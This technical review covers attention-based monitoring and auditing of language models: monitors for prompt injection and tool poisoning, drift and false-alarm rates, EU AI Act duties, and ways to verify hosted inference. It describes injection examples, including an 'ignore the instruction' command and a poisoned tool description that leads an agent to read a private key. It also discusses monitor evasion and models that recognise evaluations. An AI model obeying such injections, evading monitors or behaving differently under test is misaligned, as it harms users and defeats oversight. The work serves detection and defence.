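|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 80.0 | 27.2 | 79.3 | 58% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 96.1 | 38.0 | 94.9 | 32% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 96.5 | 35.7 | 96.0 | 67% |

The model's score depends heavily on when it does full reads. On five tasks, Qwen3-1.7B scored 89.0 when the recall head chose about 41% of tokens for recomputation, and 32.8 when a similar share was chosen at random. In one retrieval task, the full reads clustered on the numbers the model had to report, while the model used local attention for most of the introductory text and formatting.

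The speed results are less conclusive. On-Demand Attention made decoding 2.65 times as fast with 512,000 tokens of input, but in that test the researchers fixed the rate of full reads at 12.5%. The quality scores in the table required full reads at rates of 32 to 67%, in contexts of at most 64,000 tokens.

*Learning When Not to Attend Globally* (Luo, Zhang and Yan, 2025) describes All-or-Here Attention, which gives each head a switch that selects either the whole context or a local window for each token. With a window of 256 tokens, up to 93% of full-attention operations proved unnecessary. This figure counts operations in individual heads, not tokens that need only local text. In a model with 1,024 heads, the other 7% would still amount to an average of about 72 full reads per token. Feng and colleagues point out that this approach requires training the language model together with its switches.

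### Declarations as a record of what was read

When the model writes a tag naming segment 12, the tag limits attention only if the serving software enforces it. Even then, it limits only direct attention in the layers that the mask covers. The server's log of the cache blocks it left visible is a more reliable record than the tag. This log can include a few neighbouring tokens, because the software rounds each segment outwards to whole blocks.

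The log records which parts of the context the model could read, but doesn't show which of them it used. In global mode, which is the default and accounts for about 27% of the tokens that Gemma-4-31B generated, the log doesn't rule out any of the context. On-Demand Attention would produce an even coarser log, which would record only whether the model read the whole context for each token.

The log also misses information that the model gets from a segment indirectly. The method limits attention only during decoding, so segment 12's keys and values may already contain information from segments 1 to 11. A summary that the model wrote in global mode also stays visible in local mode, and the mask doesn't change the running state of Qwen-3.6-27B's recurrent layers.

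An attacker might influence the declarations, for example by planting an instruction to focus on a particular segment. A deployer who must stop the model from reading a page therefore needs a trust-based mask that the model can't switch off.

An auditor can use a replacement test to measure how much a declaration excludes. The auditor changes a segment that the model did not name, forces the same tags and earlier output, and checks whether the answer's probabilities change.

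## Monitoring attention while a model runs

A log of what a model could read helps to explain a failure afterwards. An attention monitor works during the run. It computes a score from the attention weights and raises an alert when the score looks abnormal. Unlike a gate, it leaves the model's attention unchanged. Developers build a monitor in four steps:

1. Run the model on calibration data (cases they already know to be normal or bad) and choose the heads whose attention differs most clearly between the two.
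2. Reduce those heads' attention to a score at each step of the run, such as their average attention mass on the user's task.
3. Set a threshold beyond which the score raises an alert.
4. Decide what an alert triggers, for example a second check or a halt.

### Attention Tracker

The best-known attention monitor is designed to detect prompt injection. Hung, Ko and colleagues (2024) observed in *Attention Tracker* that when a prompt contains an injected instruction, some heads shift their attention from the original instruction to the injected one. They call this the distraction effect and measure it at the last token of the prompt, just before the answer starts.

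To find these heads, they gave the model an instruction to say a certain word, followed by one of 30 random sentences. For the attack examples, they appended a command to ignore the instruction and say something else. They then compared each head's attention mass on the original instruction in the two sets, and kept the head if

μₙ − 4σₙ > μₐ + 4σₐ

Here μₙ and σₙ are the mean and standard deviation of the attention mass in normal examples, and μₐ and σₐ are the same measures in attacks. A head with μₙ = 0.60 and μₐ = 0.20 passes if both standard deviations are 0.04, but fails if they are 0.06. In Llama 3 8B, only 0.3% of heads passed, or about three of 1,024. The focus score is the average attention mass on the instruction over the chosen heads, and a score below the threshold raises an alert.

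Hung and colleagues report results as AUROC, the probability that a monitor ranks a random attack as more suspicious than a random normal case. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With five models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, Attention Tracker scored between 0.97 and 1.00 on two collections of attacks. Its score depended heavily on which heads it used. With Llama 3 on one collection, it scored 0.99 using the three chosen heads and 0.82 using all heads.

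These tests used single prompts, and one collection contained no task instructions, so the researchers used "Say xxxxxx" as the instruction for every prompt in it. Each attack example in the calibration is a normal sentence with extra text at the end, so a head could pass because it reacts to any added text. Appending a harmless sentence of the same length to the normal examples would rule this out.

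Hung and colleagues treat the score as adding almost no computation, since the model calculates attention anyway. But fused kernels don't keep the attention weights, and *PVDetector* (2026) notes that relying on those weights adds running time.

### Do the heads transfer to agents?

In *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection* (October 2026), Kawasaki and Lee tried Attention Tracker on agents, where an injection sits inside a long, structured tool output. They treated the user's task as the instruction and the tool output as the data. They also fixed a bug in the original code that could add a second start marker to the prompt and so misplace the boundaries of both spans.

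For comparison, they trained a classifier called AttnDA on the same kind of measurements. It uses every head and, apart from a small correction, gives each one the weight

w = (μₐ − μₙ) / (σₐ² + σₙ²)

A head that attends more to the task during an attack gets a positive weight. Attention Tracker's selection rule discards such heads.

The table shows AUROC averaged over the five models from the original study. "Short sentences" means calibration on the original 30 sentences, and "same benchmark" means calibration on other examples from the benchmark in that row.

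| Benchmark | Tracker, short sentences | AttnDA, short sentences | Tracker, same benchmark | AttnDA, same benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| deepset (single prompts) | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| LLMail-Inject (emails) | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| InjecAgent (tool outputs) | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| AgentDojo (agent tasks) | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.94 |

Heads chosen on short sentences were almost useless on AgentDojo. The trained classifier did much better, but only after training on AgentDojo itself. When Kawasaki and Lee trained it on one of the other benchmarks, it scored between 0.62 and 0.65. One reason is that the distraction effect is less consistent in agents. In Qwen2-1.5B, 42% of heads attended more to the user's task when an AgentDojo output contained an injection.

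The AgentDojo results come from only 51 examples. The 95% interval for the classifier's 0.94 runs from 0.84 to 1.00, and it doesn't include the uncertainty from training on so few cases.

A detector can also score high on AgentDojo for reasons that have little to do with injections. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, studied probes that read a model's hidden states instead of its attention. Under the usual test procedure, a classifier given only position in the conversation and text lengths reached an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98.

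They therefore tested probes on two harder kinds of harmless case. A clean twin is the same moment in the same task without the injection, and a look-alike is a harmless notice formatted like the injection. Ordinary probes flagged a median of 80% of the clean twins and 98% of the look-alikes. Adding such cases to the training data and changing the classifier cut these rates to 17% and 11% in applications the probes had been trained on. AttnDA and other attention classifiers need to be tested on the same kinds of cases.

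### Detecting an injection or its influence

An injection can be present without affecting the model. Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, gave two newer models 2,000 attacks each and separated the attacks the model obeyed from those it didn't. They compared both groups with the same 1,000 harmless prompts. The other methods they tested include PIShield, a hidden-state classifier trained to recognise prompts that contain injections.

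| Method | Qwen3.6-35B, obeyed | Qwen3.6-35B, not obeyed | Gemma 4 26B, obeyed | Gemma 4 26B, not obeyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Tracker | 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.64 |
| PIShield | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.98 |

Attention Tracker was much better at finding attacks that worked, which deployers most need to stop. PIShield was better at finding those that failed, perhaps because an obvious injection is easy both to recognise and to reject. This could partly explain Attention Tracker's poor result on AgentDojo, since Kawasaki and Lee scored all injections together.

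The result is only a correlation, and attention weights can be a misleading measure of influence. Successful attacks may also differ from failed ones in wording or length. For Gemma, 234 of the 569 successful attacks came from a single recipe that adds an authoritative directive to the text, so the score may partly reflect that wording.

### MindGuard

*MINDGUARD* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) monitors which parts of the context lead an agent to call a tool. Agents read tool descriptions from outside suppliers, and an attacker can plant an instruction in a description. For example, it might tell the agent to read a private key file before creating any directory. The agent then reads the key with a legitimate file reader. Because the attacker's own tool never runs, a log of tool calls doesn't show where the instruction came from.

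MindGuard acts after the model has written a call and before the call runs:

1. It divides the context into spans for the user's request, each tool description and each earlier tool result.
2. It combines the attention weights of all layers, giving the middle layers the most weight, and removes likely attention sinks. It identifies these as tokens that receive a lot of attention, spread evenly over the tokens that attend to them.
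3. For each span, it adds up the squares of the weights from the call's tokens. Squaring stops many tiny weights from adding up to a large total. A hundred weights of 0.001 have the same sum as one weight of 0.1, but the sum of their squares is only a hundredth as large.
4. For each tool that the model didn't call, it divides the description's total by the combined total of the user's request and the called tool's description.

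MindGuard raises an alert and identifies the suspect tool when a ratio exceeds the threshold. It calculates the ratios separately for the called tool's name and its arguments, because copied arguments produce much stronger attention. The table shows results for Qwen3-8B.

| Threshold | Poisoned calls detected | False alarms, no poisoned tool in context | False alarms, poisoned tool ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
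| 0.3 | 100% | 7.5% | 38.9% |
| 0.5 | 97.1% | 1.5% | 13.1% |
| 0.7 | 94.1% | 0.4% | 3.9% |
| 0.9 | 91.2% | 0.0% | 0.9% |

For every model tested, MindGuard identified the right tool in at least 95% of the attacks it detected, though the Qwen3-8B test contained only 68 poisoned calls. The ratio covers only tool descriptions, so an injection in a retrieved web page wouldn't raise it. A harmless description that tells the model to use another tool first might cause a false alarm.

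### The Fatigue Index

Monitors can also look for gradual deterioration. Marwah, Garimella and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Fatigue in Autoregressive Transformers*, propose a Fatigue Index for answers that become repetitive or lose track of the prompt. They use "fatigue" only as an analogy. At every second token of the answer, they compute

FI = 0.40(1 − A) + 0.35E + 0.25D

- A is the attention mass on the first 64 tokens of the prompt, averaged over the heads in the last layer.
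- E measures how far the entropy of the next-token probabilities falls outside a "healthy" band from 3.8 to 5.0.
- D is the distance between the model's current internal vector and its vector at the end of the prompt, as a share of a fixed maximum.

All three lie between 0 and 1, and a higher index means more deterioration.

The paper's summary gives an AUROC of 0.95, while the detailed results give 0.976 for identifying the most repetitive quarter of answers to one set of questions. In the same test, entropy alone scored 0.954 and the distance D alone scored 0.929. Low attention to the prompt scored 0.307, which is worse than chance, so the model tended to attend more to the prompt when giving the most repetitive answers. This may be because the first 64 tokens usually include the attention sink.

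Marwah and colleagues gave attention the largest weight in the index because they consider it the most direct sign that a model is following instructions. In this test, however, attention changed in the opposite direction from the one expected. The researchers didn't test whether the index predicts instruction failures. The AUROC measures only how well the index detects repetition, which entropy detects almost as well without access to attention.

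The paper covers nine models of 1 to 13 billion parameters, but the AUROC comes from another small model, OPT-2.7B. For the nine, the researchers report only how entropy and distance behaved. Mean entropy was below 3.8 in all nine, so a deployer would have to set a new healthy band for each model. The index is also a weak early warning, because its correlation with repetition was only 0.38 to 0.43 over the first 20 tokens, compared with 0.82 to 0.86 over answers of up to 120 tokens.

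Marwah and colleagues switch the alert on at an index of 0.50 and off at 0.40 to keep it from flickering. This cut the number of switches from about 20 per answer to fewer than two. But the average index was above 0.8, so the alert was probably on for most of a typical answer.

Longer contexts make this worse. The only length test compared inputs of 192 and 1,446 tokens, and attention to the prompt was near zero from the start with the longer input. The attention term then contributes almost its full 0.40, which is nearly enough by itself to keep the alert from switching off, so even a small contribution from the other two terms would keep it on. The prompt may still influence the answer through earlier layers or relay, which the last layer's attention doesn't measure.

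### Drift with context length

A monitor drifts when its score changes for reasons unrelated to the problem it should detect. Hung and colleagues found that the focus score fell only slightly as the data got longer and concluded that length has little effect, but their prompts were much shorter than an agent's. In Kawasaki and Lee's plot for Llama 3 8B, the scores of harmless and attacked prompts largely overlapped on AgentDojo, where prompts were far longer than in deepset. The two datasets also differ in format, so the plot can't show how much of the overlap is due to length.

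Dispersion alone should cause some drift. In an example with invented numbers, a head gives a fixed task instruction 60% of its attention in a harmless context of 1,000 tokens. An injected sentence lowers this to 20%. The context then grows with similar harmless text, while the instruction and the injected sentence keep their logits.

| Context length | Attention on the task, harmless | Attention on the task, with injection |
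|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 60% | 20% |
| 10,000 | 13% | 9% |
| 100,000 | 1.5% | 1.4% |

A threshold of 40% separates harmless prompts from those containing an injection at 1,000 tokens, but flags every harmless prompt at 10,000. Lowering the threshold for longer contexts removes these false alarms. But at 100,000 tokens, the injection changes the score by less than a tenth of a percentage point, so ordinary differences between texts would hide it at any threshold.

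The ratio of attention on two spans resists this kind of drift because extra text shrinks all the existing weights in a head by the same factor. MindGuard's ratio has this property within a single head, and Wang and colleagues found that registering more tools didn't reduce its accuracy. But if attention disperses faster in some heads than in others, a ratio calculated from their combined attention can still shift.

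The operator of a deployed system can easily spot rising false alarms by grouping normal traffic by context length and comparing the share of cases flagged in each group. A share that rises with context length is a sign of drift. Missed attacks are harder to notice because real attacks are rare, so the operator has to plant test injections at each length and count how many the monitor catches. The operator should repeat both checks whenever the model, system prompt or prompt template changes.

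Calibrating on long contexts is the obvious remedy but can be expensive. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that training hidden-state probes on long contexts cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. A redesigned probe trained only on short contexts had almost the same test error, 2.53% compared with 2.38%. Attention monitors might benefit from a similar redesign, though their scores depend on length in a different way.

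### Thresholds and false alarms

The share of a monitor's alerts that are real depends on its threshold and on how common bad cases are, so an operator can't work it out from AUROC alone. Suppose one case in a thousand is bad, and a monitor flags 95% of bad cases and 5% of harmless ones. Among 100,000 cases, it flags 95 of the 100 bad ones and 4,995 of the 99,900 harmless ones. Only 95 of its 5,090 alerts, or about 2%, are real.

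In general, if p is the share of cases that are bad, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share of alerts that are real is

p · d / (p · d + (1 − p) · f)

| False-alarm rate | Real alerts, 1 bad case in 1,000 | Real alerts, 1 bad case in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2% | 16% |
| 1% | 9% | 49% |
| 0.1% | 49% | 91% |
| 0.01% | 90% | 99% |

The detection rate is 95% throughout the table. Raising it to 100% would barely help, so a very low false-alarm rate matters most when monitoring for rare events.

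Few studies are large enough to demonstrate a very low false-alarm rate. At its strictest threshold, MindGuard raised no false alarms in 479 clean cases with Qwen3-8B, which is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 0.6%. At that rate, if one call in a thousand were poisoned, as few as one alert in eight might be real. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean cases without a false alarm.

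Repeated checks make a false alarm more likely over the course of a run. If an agent makes 50 tool calls and the monitor has a 1% chance of a false alarm at each, about 39% of harmless runs will trigger at least one alert, assuming the errors are independent. The operator should therefore calculate the false alarm rate per run as well as per check.

A practical way to set a threshold is to flag a fixed share of normal traffic, such as 1%. This needs no examples of attacks, but the traffic has to come from the application the monitor will protect. Kale and Vishwanath tested a simple text classifier in applications it hadn't trained on. It caught 87% of successful attacks with a threshold set on the new application's traffic, and 38% with a threshold carried over from the training applications. Their improved probe caught 74% with the new threshold and 82% with the carried-over one, so the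 direction of the error is hard to predict. None of the detection rates in these studies covers attackers who adapt their text to the monitor.

### What an alert should trigger

What an alert can prevent depends on when its score becomes available. Attention Tracker produces its score before the first word of the answer, so the software can remove the suspicious text and start again. MindGuard can stop a tool call before it runs. The Fatigue Index can only interrupt an answer already under way, and Marwah and colleagues leave to future work whether interrupting it improves the result.

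If about 2% of alerts are real, halting the agent at every alert would stop about 53 harmless cases for each attack. It is usually more practical to send flagged cases to a slower second check, such as another model that reads the conversation. Suppose this check confirms 95% of real alerts and 1% of false ones, and its errors are independent of the monitor's. Then about 64% of the confirmed alerts would be real, and the two stages together would catch 90% of attacks.

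The second check also takes time, and the first threshold largely determines how much. Kale and Vishwanath estimated this for traffic in which 1% of tool outputs contain an attack. At the default threshold, an ordinary probe sent 315,000 of every million outputs to the second check, and their improved probe sent 74,000. At one second per output, the second check would take 88 hours with the ordinary probe and 21 hours with the improved one.

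The response to an alert should also depend on how much harm a mistake would do. Before a payment or a deletion, asking the user to confirm is reasonable even if most alerts are false. If the monitor only finds that attention to the system prompt has fallen, the software can repeat the relevant instruction near the latest question, which adds a few tokens and does little harm if the alert is false.

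## Writing and auditing a requirement on attention

An attention requirement is a written limit on an attention statistic, or on what a model may read, with a tolerance and a test. Unlike a monitor's threshold, which binds only the operator who sets it, a requirement in a law or contract can turn a claim about attention into an obligation that someone outside the company has to check.

### What EU law covers

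EU law sets no rule for attention patterns. The EU AI Act's provisions on technical documentation, robustness and model evaluation don't mention them. Neither do the rules on model reports and evaluations in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), a voluntary code that providers can use to show they comply with the Act.

Several general duties could still cover attention. Annex XI of the Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document the architecture and explain the key design choices. A provider might therefore have to explain why each layer reads only 2,048 tokens at a time. Annex XII, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, lists what providers must tell companies that build on their models. The list includes the maximum size of inputs, with context window length as an example. A provider can meet that duty by stating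 a maximum of a million tokens, however little attention a system prompt receives at that length.

Providers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, have stricter duties. *Annex IV* requires them to document the system's general logic, cybersecurity measures and robustness metrics, and to include dated and signed test reports. *Article 15* requires these systems to resist outsiders who try to alter their output by exploiting vulnerabilities, as happens in prompt injection. The UK government's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) names indirect prompt injection among the risks that distinguish AI from other software.

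The EU AI Act requires only an "appropriate" level of robustness. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in both this duty and the corresponding one for general-purpose models. Article 15 doesn't apply until 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as recruitment, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that existing EU safety law covers.

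The Code comes closest to addressing attention. According to the European Commission, its safety chapter concerns only the few providers of the most advanced models. Signatories must tell the AI Office, the Commission's regulator for general-purpose models, how they intend the model to prioritise different kinds of instructions, and must include the system prompt. An auditor can compare the model's behaviour with that description. The Code also says that evaluators should have access, where appropriate, to activations, gradients and logits. Activations are a model's internal vectors, including the queries and keys from which an auditor can compute attention weights. "Logits" here means the model's output scores, not attention logits.

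### The Commission's power to evaluate models

Since Article 92 came into force on 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models itself. It can do so when the information a provider has supplied is not enough to judge the provider's compliance, or when the AI Office is investigating risks that could affect the whole EU. Before evaluating a model, the Commission can use Article 91 to request the provider's documentation and any further information it needs.

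*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) specifies that the Commission may demand access to a model's source code, its parameters and the servers that host it, as well as the ability to inspect and modify the system's state while someone is using the model. With that access, evaluators could record attention weights and mask a passage to test its influence. The Commission can appoint independent experts as evaluators. Where confidentiality requires it, the Commission can also make the provider stop logging the evaluators' access, which would make it harder to adapt the model to the test.

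These powers don't create a requirement on attention. Low attention to a system prompt doesn't break a rule by itself, so the Commission would have to connect it to an existing duty, such as managing a serious risk. A company that wants a specific guarantee has to write it into a contract.

### Four forms of requirement

The examples in this table are invented.

| Form | Example | What an auditor needs |
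|---|---|---|
| Minimum attention mass | The system prompt gets at least 5% of attention in 20 listed heads | Attention weights, or the queries and keys to compute them |
| Reading ban | No token outside a marked file can attend to the file | Code, trust labels, caches and internal vectors |
| Error bound | A head's output differs from full attention by over 5% in fewer than one case in 20 | Queries, keys and values from sampled steps |
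| Behavioural test | The model breaks an instruction in fewer than 1% of conversations | A text interface and control of the system prompt |

A minimum attention mass guarantees only that certain heads put weight on the span. Measuring it can reveal dilution in long contexts, but it is the easiest requirement to meet without making the model follow its instructions. A provider could count the attention sink as part of the system prompt, pad the prompt with filler, or add a logit bias in heads that barely affect the output. The rule therefore has to exclude the sink and fix the span, the heads, the query positions and the context length in advance. For a gated model, it should also require the provider to report the gate values.

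A reading ban can secure much more, because a complete ban, such as the span veto, also stops attacks nobody has thought of yet. The usual loophole is a scope that is too narrow. For example, a provider could mask the text only during decoding, or let another model summarise it and label the summary as trusted. The ban should therefore cover prefill, cached keys and values, and anything derived from the text. The auditor can check the ban with the same replacement test used for any other hard mask.

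An error bound, such as an (ε, δ) guarantee, limits how far a faster method can deviate from full attention. That helps a customer who suspects the host of using a less accurate method, but a method can stay within its tolerance and still drop an instruction. If full attention already gives the system prompt too little weight at 200,000 tokens, a perfect approximation will too. For models trained to attend to selected tokens, such as DeepSeek-V3.2, full attention isn't the intended computation. The auditor should wait until after the run to choose which steps to recompute. Otherwise the host could use exact attention on those steps and a less accurate method everywhere else.

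A behavioural test measures what a customer usually cares about, and it works with any architecture. But a provider can train a model on the test questions, test only short contexts, or submit a different version from the one customers use. A model that refuses every request would pass a test that counts only forbidden answers, so the test should also include ordinary tasks.

Auditing these requirements takes different levels of access. With black-box access, an auditor sees only the model's text and perhaps its token probabilities, which is enough for a behavioural test. With grey-box access, the provider also supplies some internal data, such as recorded attention weights. The auditor can then check a minimum mass or an error bound, but has to trust that the data are genuine. With white-box access, the auditor can also see the parameters and change the computation. Auditing a reading ban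 requires white-box access, because the auditor has to inspect the mask and the vectors outside it.

### Auditing one instruction

Suppose a bank uses a hosted model as an assistant, with a system prompt that forbids writing out a full account number. The contract requires that fewer than 1% of conversations contain a violation at context lengths of 4,000, 32,000 and 200,000 tokens.

1. For each length, the auditor draws 300 different conversations from an agreed mix. Each contains an account number and ends with a question that invites the model to repeat it. A program searches the answers for the number, including versions with spaces or dashes.
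2. The auditor runs the same conversations with neutral text of the same length in place of the instruction. If the model rarely writes out the number even then, passing the main test means little.
3. The auditor runs them again with the instruction repeated next to the final question, to find out whether the model can follow it at that context length.
4. If the host allows it, the auditor also records the attention mass on the instruction at the last token of each prompt. This uses heads chosen on other conversations and leaves out the sink.

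The following results are invented.

| Context length | Breaches, normal prompt | Breaches, neutral text | Breaches, instruction repeated | Attention on the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 0 of 300 | 212 of 300 | 0 of 300 | 6% |
| 32,000 | 0 of 300 | 221 of 300 | 0 of 300 | 0.8% |
| 200,000 | 9 of 300 | 218 of 300 | 0 of 300 | 0.13% |

**Sample size.** If the true breach rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no breach in 300 independent conversations would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. Seeing none therefore puts the rate below about 1% with 95% confidence. The auditor needs 300 conversations at each of the three lengths, because splitting 300 among them would only show that each rate is below about 3%. Testing three lengths requires no further correction, since the assistant has to pass at all of them. If its true rate is 1% or more at any length, its chance of passing overall is below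 5%.

A rule that allows no breaches will also fail many good systems. An assistant with a true breach rate of 0.1% would complete all 900 conversations without a breach only 41% of the time. Allowing one breach in 473 conversations at each length gives the same 95% confidence and raises that assistant's chance of passing to 77%. The contract has to set the number of breaches allowed before the test starts, or the parties could keep adding conversations until the result suits them.

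**Interpreting the results.** The assistant passes at 4,000 and 32,000 tokens and fails at 200,000, where the true breach rate is probably between 1.4% and 5.6%. The instruction clearly has an effect, because without it the model writes out the number in about 70% of conversations. The model can also follow the instruction in a long context, since repeating it near the question removed all the breaches. The bank could try this repetition as an easy remedy.

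If the contract had required an attention mass of at least 1%, the assistant would have failed at 32,000 tokens, even though it broke the rule in none of the 300 conversations at that length. Falling attention is a plausible cause of the breaches at 200,000 tokens, but this table isn't enough to establish that. An auditor with white-box access could add a logit bias of 1.8 to the instruction, which restores the share of attention it had at 32,000 tokens, and separately add the same bias to unrelated text as a placebo. If only the first change removes the breaches, low attention probably caused them.

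The 1% bound applies only to conversations drawn the same way. Repeating one conversation 300 times would support a claim only about that conversation. The audit is also fairly large, since the model must process about 212 million tokens across the three versions.

### Checking that the host ran the stated computation

After the audit, the host could switch to a smaller model or an attention method that uses less compute without telling the bank. Researchers have proposed ways for an outsider to check the computation without repeating all of it.

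VeriAttn, from *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (Chen, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), relies on a trusted execution environment. This is a protected part of a processor whose code and memory even the host's operating system can't alter. An ordinary graphics processor computes attention, and the trusted environment checks the results as follows:

1. For each token, the graphics processor returns the exponentials of the logits, y₁, y₂, …, and the sum of the value vectors weighted by them, u.
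2. The trusted environment holds secret random whole numbers a₁, a₂, … and tests whether ln(y₁^a₁ · y₂^a₂ · …) equals a₁s₁ + a₂s₂ + …, where the s are the logits. It can calculate the second sum cheaply by first adding up the keys, each multiplied by its secret number, and then taking one dot product with the query.
3. It also holds a secret random vector w and tests whether u · w equals y₁(v₁ · w) + y₂(v₂ · w) + …, where the v are the value vectors.
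4. If both tests pass, it adds up the exponentials to get the softmax denominator and does the final division itself.

In the "The cat slept" example, the logits are 2, 1 and 0. With secret numbers 3, 1 and 2, the sum in the second step is 7, and the correct exponentials also give 7. If the graphics processor doubled the exponential for "cat", the result would be 7.69 and the test would fail. Dividing the exponential for "The" by e and multiplying the one for "cat" by e³ would still give 7, but reliably finding such a combination requires knowing the secret numbers.

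Rounding makes even correctly computed results differ slightly, so the tests have to tolerate small differences. On Qwen3-14B, VeriAttn caught all 4,000 injected errors and rejected none of 4,000 clean runs. The injected errors were random, and an attacker might design smaller ones that stay within the tolerance. Chen and colleagues tested prompts of at most 6,000 tokens and answers of at most 10,000. The trusted environment checks every exponential during prefill, so it would have to check about 480 times as many for a prompt of 131,072 tokens as for one of 6,000.

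The trusted environment ends up with verified exponentials and their sum, which are enough to calculate a span's attention mass. A developer could extend VeriAttn to sign that figure, so an auditor could rely on it without seeing the model's parameters.

*TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to check only a sample of the computation. The host records the residual stream after every layer and sends the verifier a commitment, a short cryptographic tag that it can't later match to different data. The verifier then chooses some entries to check. The host reveals those entries and the inputs that produced them, and the verifier recomputes the entries from those inputs and the model's parameters. Because the host commits before it learns the verifier's choice, it can't correct only the entries that the verifier will see.

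On LLaMA2-13B, this added 0.97% to the host's running time. Verification took 12 milliseconds without a graphics processor, and attack detection accuracy was 96%. The main limitation is that the verifier can catch only errors in what it samples. If it picks a tampered layer with probability p and checks k random entries in it, of which a share ρ are wrong, it catches the tampering with a probability of at least

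p · [1 − (1 − ρ)^k]

With p at 0.5 and 100 entries checked, the chance of detection is about 50% if a tenth of the layer's entries are wrong, but only 0.5% if one in 10,000 is. The commitments also cover the residual stream, not the attention weights, so an auditor would have to recompute the attention mass on a system prompt from the recorded vectors of every token in the context.

Both methods can show that the host ran the stated computation, but a correctly executed computation can still have a bad attention pattern. If the stated model gives a malicious page 80% of a head's attention and follows its instructions, a correct run will pass every check. So will a correct run of a stated sparse attention method that skips the system prompt. The bank still needs its behavioural test. Verification adds evidence that the model behind later conversations is the one that passed that test.

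### Whether rules should govern internals or behaviour

The evidence on attention weights is a strong argument against regulating them directly. For example, HIPO's training improved compliance with system prompts while barely changing the attention on those prompts. A rule that set a minimum attention mass would give providers a reason to raise the mass whether or not compliance improved.

Such rules would also go out of date quickly. In DeepSeek-V4, an attention weight can belong to an entry that merges several tokens, and in some Qwen models only every fourth layer uses softmax attention. A legal definition based on the share of attention each token receives would already fit these models poorly and could discourage developers from using better designs.

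A broader objection is that making a model readable doesn't make it governable. People govern a decision by tracing how it came about, challenging it, reversing it if necessary and holding someone responsible. Suppose a lender's model rejects a loan application, and the lender shows the applicant that 40% of a head's attention fell on their income. This doesn't establish that income decided the outcome, and it gives the applicant no way to appeal. It could also do harm if the applicant mistakes it for an explanation. The model's own written reasons have a similar weakness, because the model generates them like any other text and they may not describe the computation that led to the rejection.

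Giving evaluators deeper access to a model's internals could also expose the model to theft, so Samwald and colleagues require providers to consider the security risks.

Supporters of internal access can reply that behavioural tests may stop being reliable. Apollo Research (2026) reports that recent frontier models have recognised evaluations and said so, and warns that this could undermine assessments of the kind the AI Act requires. A model that follows its instructions only when it suspects a test would pass the bank's audit. Requiring a minimum attention mass might not catch it, because the model could attend to the instructions equally whether or not it suspects a test. But evaluators with white-box access could look in the hidden states for signals that the model recognises the test, and check whether its behaviour changes when they suppress those signals.

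Some rules on a model's internals also provide guarantees that behavioural tests can't. For example, a correctly implemented reading ban holds however the prompt is worded. After 300 test conversations without a breach, the breach rate could still be almost 1%, and an attacker needs only one wording that works.

The objection about governability is right that showing people attention weights gives them no power over a decision. Better records can partly help. If the lender keeps the full context and the exact model version, a reviewer can change the applicant's income, rerun the model and see whether the decision changes. But someone still needs the authority to reverse the rejection, which a technical requirement can't give them.

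For most purposes, the obligation should concern the model's behaviour, and auditors should have enough access to internals to investigate failures and confirm which model they are testing. A binding rule on internals makes most sense when a text must have no influence at all, because a complete ban on reading the text achieves that.
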